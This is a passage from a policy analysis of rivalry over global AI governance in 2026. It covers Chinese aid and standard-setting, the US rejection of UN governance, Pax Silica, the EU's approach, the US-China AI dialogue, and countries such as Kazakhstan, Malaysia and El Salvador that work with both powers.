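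If this explanation is right, China would concentrate on large markets, courses would feature Chinese products, and companies would stop giving models away once doing so was no longer profitable. The last of these may have begun, since participants in the same discussion noticed Chinese companies moving towards a mix of open and closed releases under commercial pressure. A government that cared mainly about development would probably push them to stay open, but the chair's statement from Shanghai left the choice to the companies.

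Some Chinese projects fit either explanation. At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, which could give a health ministry ideas but also serve as a sales catalogue for a Chinese company.

### Influence over technical standards

A technical standard might specify how to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, or how two AI agents exchange information. Companies whose products already fit the standard save money, while their competitors have to adapt. Tim Rühlig, a European researcher who studies Chinese standard-setting, argued in 2020 that standards also bring political power, because they make countries dependent on whoever controls the technology.

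China has experience with this at the ITU. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own.

China is now doing something similar with tests of AI models. At the AI for Good summit that followed the Global Dialogue, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under Li Lecheng's ministry, launched an initiative on model evaluation. Tanner and colleagues report that the initiative called on organisations worldwide to pool their testing abilities and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Pooling could help a country that has no laboratory. But whoever writes the questions decides what the test can find. For example, a benchmark with no questions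 on Chinese politics would not detect the censorship in some Chinese models.

If China's main aim were to shape standards, officials who had taken its courses would attend standards meetings and support Chinese proposals more often than officials from similar countries who had not taken them. Nobody appears to have checked this for AI. Countries with large AI industries normally want to shape standards, and the United States and Europe do too. The concern is stronger if poorer countries adopt Chinese tests that they cannot examine or change.

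### Votes and standing at the UN

Developing countries have helped Beijing at the UN before. In 1971 the General Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing, and 26 of the 76 votes in favour came from African states.

There is also statistical evidence that politics affects Chinese aid. In a 2018 article on Chinese finance to Africa after 2000, the economist Axel Dreher and colleagues found that foreign policy, including how countries voted at the UN, helped explain who received aid on generous terms. Economic interests better explained who received loans on harder terms. AI training is a form of aid, so Beijing may also favour its supporters when it hands out places. Testing that would require a list of places by country, which China does not appear to have published.

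There is little evidence from AI diplomacy itself. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained on Russia's AI draft in November 2026, so working closely with Beijing does not seem to commit a country to voting with Beijing's partners. Zambia might have found it harder to abstain on a Chinese draft.

China can gain standing at the UN, even without winning votes, by supporting a process that the United States opposes. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, linked the Dialogue's launch to a shift in global power and noted that the United States had spoken out against UN governance of AI at a Security Council debate the day before.

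Some Chinese commentators believe this standing has already changed American policy. According to Asia Times (2026), they say Washington sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after 28 countries joined China in founding WAICO in July. The dates do not fit that account well, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to launch government talks on AI (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026), two months before anyone signed the WAICO agreement.

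### Opposition to export controls

China has an interest in persuading other countries that American chip controls are unfair. Yao argues that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries with fewer choices and make cooperation more expensive. He thus presents a Chinese complaint as a problem for developing countries in general. There is some truth in this, since a data centre in Southeast Asia may lose Chinese customers because of an American rule.

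The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Yao's institute, stated the Chinese side of the complaint more clearly in its analysis of the May summit, writing that pressure within the United States for tighter chip controls had not diminished. It also cited a White House memorandum that accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, or train new models on their answers. If the accusation is right, American companies have unwillingly helped fund what China gives away.

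If this explanation is right, one would expect objections to the controls even in statements mainly about helping poor countries, and they do appear there. The Group of Friends' statement in Geneva asked for stable supply chains and an end to unlawful economic measures, as well as data centres and funding. The explanation also suggests that China would soften its language if Washington relaxed the controls.

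Washington has partly relaxed its export controls and lets Chinese companies with a licence buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry. So few orders would be surprising if Beijing mainly wanted to buy American chips. It may care more about the machines needed to make its own, or it may not want to rely on a licence that Washington can withdraw.

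### The American case against UN governance

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024. Since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has opposed most of the UN efforts on AI that followed.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of its members are American.

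Later that month, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump also opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

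China sent a minister to Geneva, while the United States sent a relatively junior official, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She stressed AI adoption, economic growth and uses of the technology that preserve liberty, Tanner and colleagues report.

The American objection fits the Global Dialogue rather badly, since the Dialogue cannot make binding rules and the Panel cannot even recommend policies. It is more reasonable as a worry about the future, because governments must agree on shared priorities in 2027, and priorities can later become standards that companies have to follow. But a worried government has more influence over the wording of those priorities if it takes part. Participants in the July discussion agreed that American involvement would improve any international forum's chances of progress.

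### American exports and Pax Silica

The United States has its own offer to other countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips and data centres with models, security and applications for fields such as health, education and farming. The government can support the ones it selects, for example with loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

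In New Delhi, Kratsios presented building on American technology as the way to "real AI sovereignty", according to New India Abroad (2026). Under Jia Guide's definition in Geneva, a country is sovereign if nobody stops it from buying Chinese products. Both definitions suit the seller, because neither requires the supplier to make the buyer less dependent.

Kratsios also announced a Tech Corps, through which the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would send people with technical skills to help partner countries use AI. Volunteers who work in a clinic or ministry for months could teach skills that a week-long course in Beijing cannot. They would also help install American products, so the programme may be partly a way to win sales, as China's courses may be.

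Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is about supply chains. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on cooperation in chips, AI and critical minerals. At its second summit, in June 2026, ten partners joined, bringing the total to 24:

- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama in Latin America
- Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU itself in Europe
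- Kazakhstan in Central Asia

The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement at the summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. That is more than the 29 that signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, but signing a joint statement commits a government to much less than joining a treaty organisation.

Developing countries can gain investment from Pax Silica. Bernama's *Philippines Joins US-Led Pax Silica; Plan for Industrial Hub in Luzon Unveiled* (2026) reports that when the Philippines joined in April 2026, it and the United States announced a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon for AI and related industries. If companies build there, the zone could create skilled jobs, which training courses do not. Panama is due to test a digital system that would speed up shipments of chips and minerals through its ports.

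US public funding is modest so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, so the total cannot exceed $150 million, a twentieth of what Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

Pax Silica also suits some countries, such as Chile with its lithium and Panama with its canal, better than others. None of the ten partners that joined in June is African, although African governments made some of the strongest requests for help in Geneva.

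After the US government held back the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, many Pax Silica members also wanted assurances that they would keep access to the best American models. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the briefing with Tanner, argued in July that holding back the model had badly damaged Washington's hopes of exporting American AI. This gives China a useful argument, because nobody can withdraw a model that a ministry has already downloaded.

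Washington sees those downloadable models as a danger. Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He has a point about misuse, but American companies also release open models. Keeping the best closed American models ahead does not protect a hospital in Ghana that cannot afford them.

### The European Union's approach

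The EU supports the UN process and wants it to involve more than governments. In the EU's Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission called the Dialogue a "unique moment" and said that involving other participants mattered equally. China, by contrast, prefers states to lead. Viola also stressed the need for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies.

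The EU set out its wider approach in an international digital strategy in June 2025. It offers partner countries public and private investment in digital infrastructure, and help with skills and regulation. Much of the money comes through Global Gateway, the EU's programme for infrastructure abroad. The EU had already helped pay for an undersea cable between Portugal and Brazil, which opened in 2021 and gives researchers in Latin America a direct connection to Europe. Such projects are slower and less visible than a free chatbot, but they meet a need that many governments raised in Geneva.

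European help with regulation may be the most distinctive part. A country that wants enforceable rules, as Eswatini's prime minister did, can study the EU's AI Act, which has binding duties and fines. It can also learn from the EU's difficulties with the Act. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months, and a small ministry that copied the whole law might struggle to enforce it.

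Europe has fewer models and chips to offer than the United States or China, so a partner may follow European rules while running American or Chinese systems. The EU is also less neutral than its support for the UN might suggest. It joined Pax Silica along with the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose most advanced chipmaking machines China cannot buy. European governments may see membership as a sensible way to protect their supply chains, but Beijing is likely to see it as another "small circle".

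### The China-US AI Dialogue

China and the United States held direct talks on AI while competing for partners. The first round under President Trump took place in September 2026 as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their only previous round was in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua still called it AI.

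Two days later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the US-China talks were closer to the American model of governance, whether they marked a change in China's position, and whether they were enough to govern AI globally. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China still wanted the UN to be the "main channel" but was also willing to talk to the United States. He called the bilateral talks an "important pathway" for developing AI for good and a natural part of stable relations, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He did not say directly whether the talks would be enough.

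Guo's answer is reasonable but incomplete. Two countries with nuclear weapons and the most capable AI systems need a quick way to tell each other that an AI-driven cyberattack was an accident. A yearly meeting of 193 countries cannot provide one. The UN Dialogue also excludes military AI, which the two presidents discussed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This appears to go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

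The tension with China's UN-first position would grow if the US-China talks moved from incidents to rules. Ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they agreed on how to test the most advanced models, their method could become a global standard before any other government had seen it, because most of the companies that make such models are American or Chinese. That would conflict with China's position that a few countries should not write rules for everyone.

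The two governments could easily reduce that tension by giving their testing methods to the Scientific Panel and opening them to comment at the next Global Dialogue. They could also promise to warn other countries about incidents that might affect them. Neither step would require Washington to accept UN rules, though it might dislike appearing to report to the UN.

The talks have so far produced little that outsiders can examine. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the presidents' November meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, a move analysts saw as a test of the improved relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit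 in Miami.

### Countries that work with both powers

**Kazakhstan** joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the agreement to create WAICO three weeks later. Between those dates, its deputy prime minister told the Geneva meeting that the country was open to cooperation and was building a digital corridor "between East and West", according to the UN transcript. He also described two new supercomputers and plans for data centres that would use at least a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

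Joining both groups has required little of Kazakhstan so far, because the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and WAICO is not yet running. Kazakhstan could face harder choices over the data centres, since one of the supercomputers uses Nvidia chips and Washington can attach conditions to the sale of more, including limits on Chinese customers.

**Malaysia** combines the two powers' technology more directly. Besides the Chinese chips and DeepSeek models at Skyvast Cloud, Yao reports that Malaysia's national AI platform and a talent laboratory have adapted open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Microsoft and Google each announced investments of about $2 billion in the country in May 2024. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also helped enforce American chip controls by requiring permits to export advanced American AI chips. The Malaysian system, which Yao calls "sovereign", still depends on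 foreign chips and models, so Malaysia's independence comes largely from having more than one supplier.

**El Salvador** leans further towards the United States. It told the Geneva meeting that it had joined Pax Silica. Its ambassador in Washington described membership as recognition of its progress in digitising public services, according to Dinero. American companies already supply much of the technology in its schools. Yet El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue, the kind of process that Washington rejects. It also has good relations with Beijing, which paid for the national library that opened in San Salvador in 2023, and it belongs to the Latin American bloc with which Xi has promised to set up an AI centre.

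Competition between the powers helps these governments bargain, mostly because they have something to offer. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and lies between China and Europe, while Malaysia tests and packages a large share of the world's chips. Lesotho has none of these advantages and may have to take whatever training or free software it is offered.
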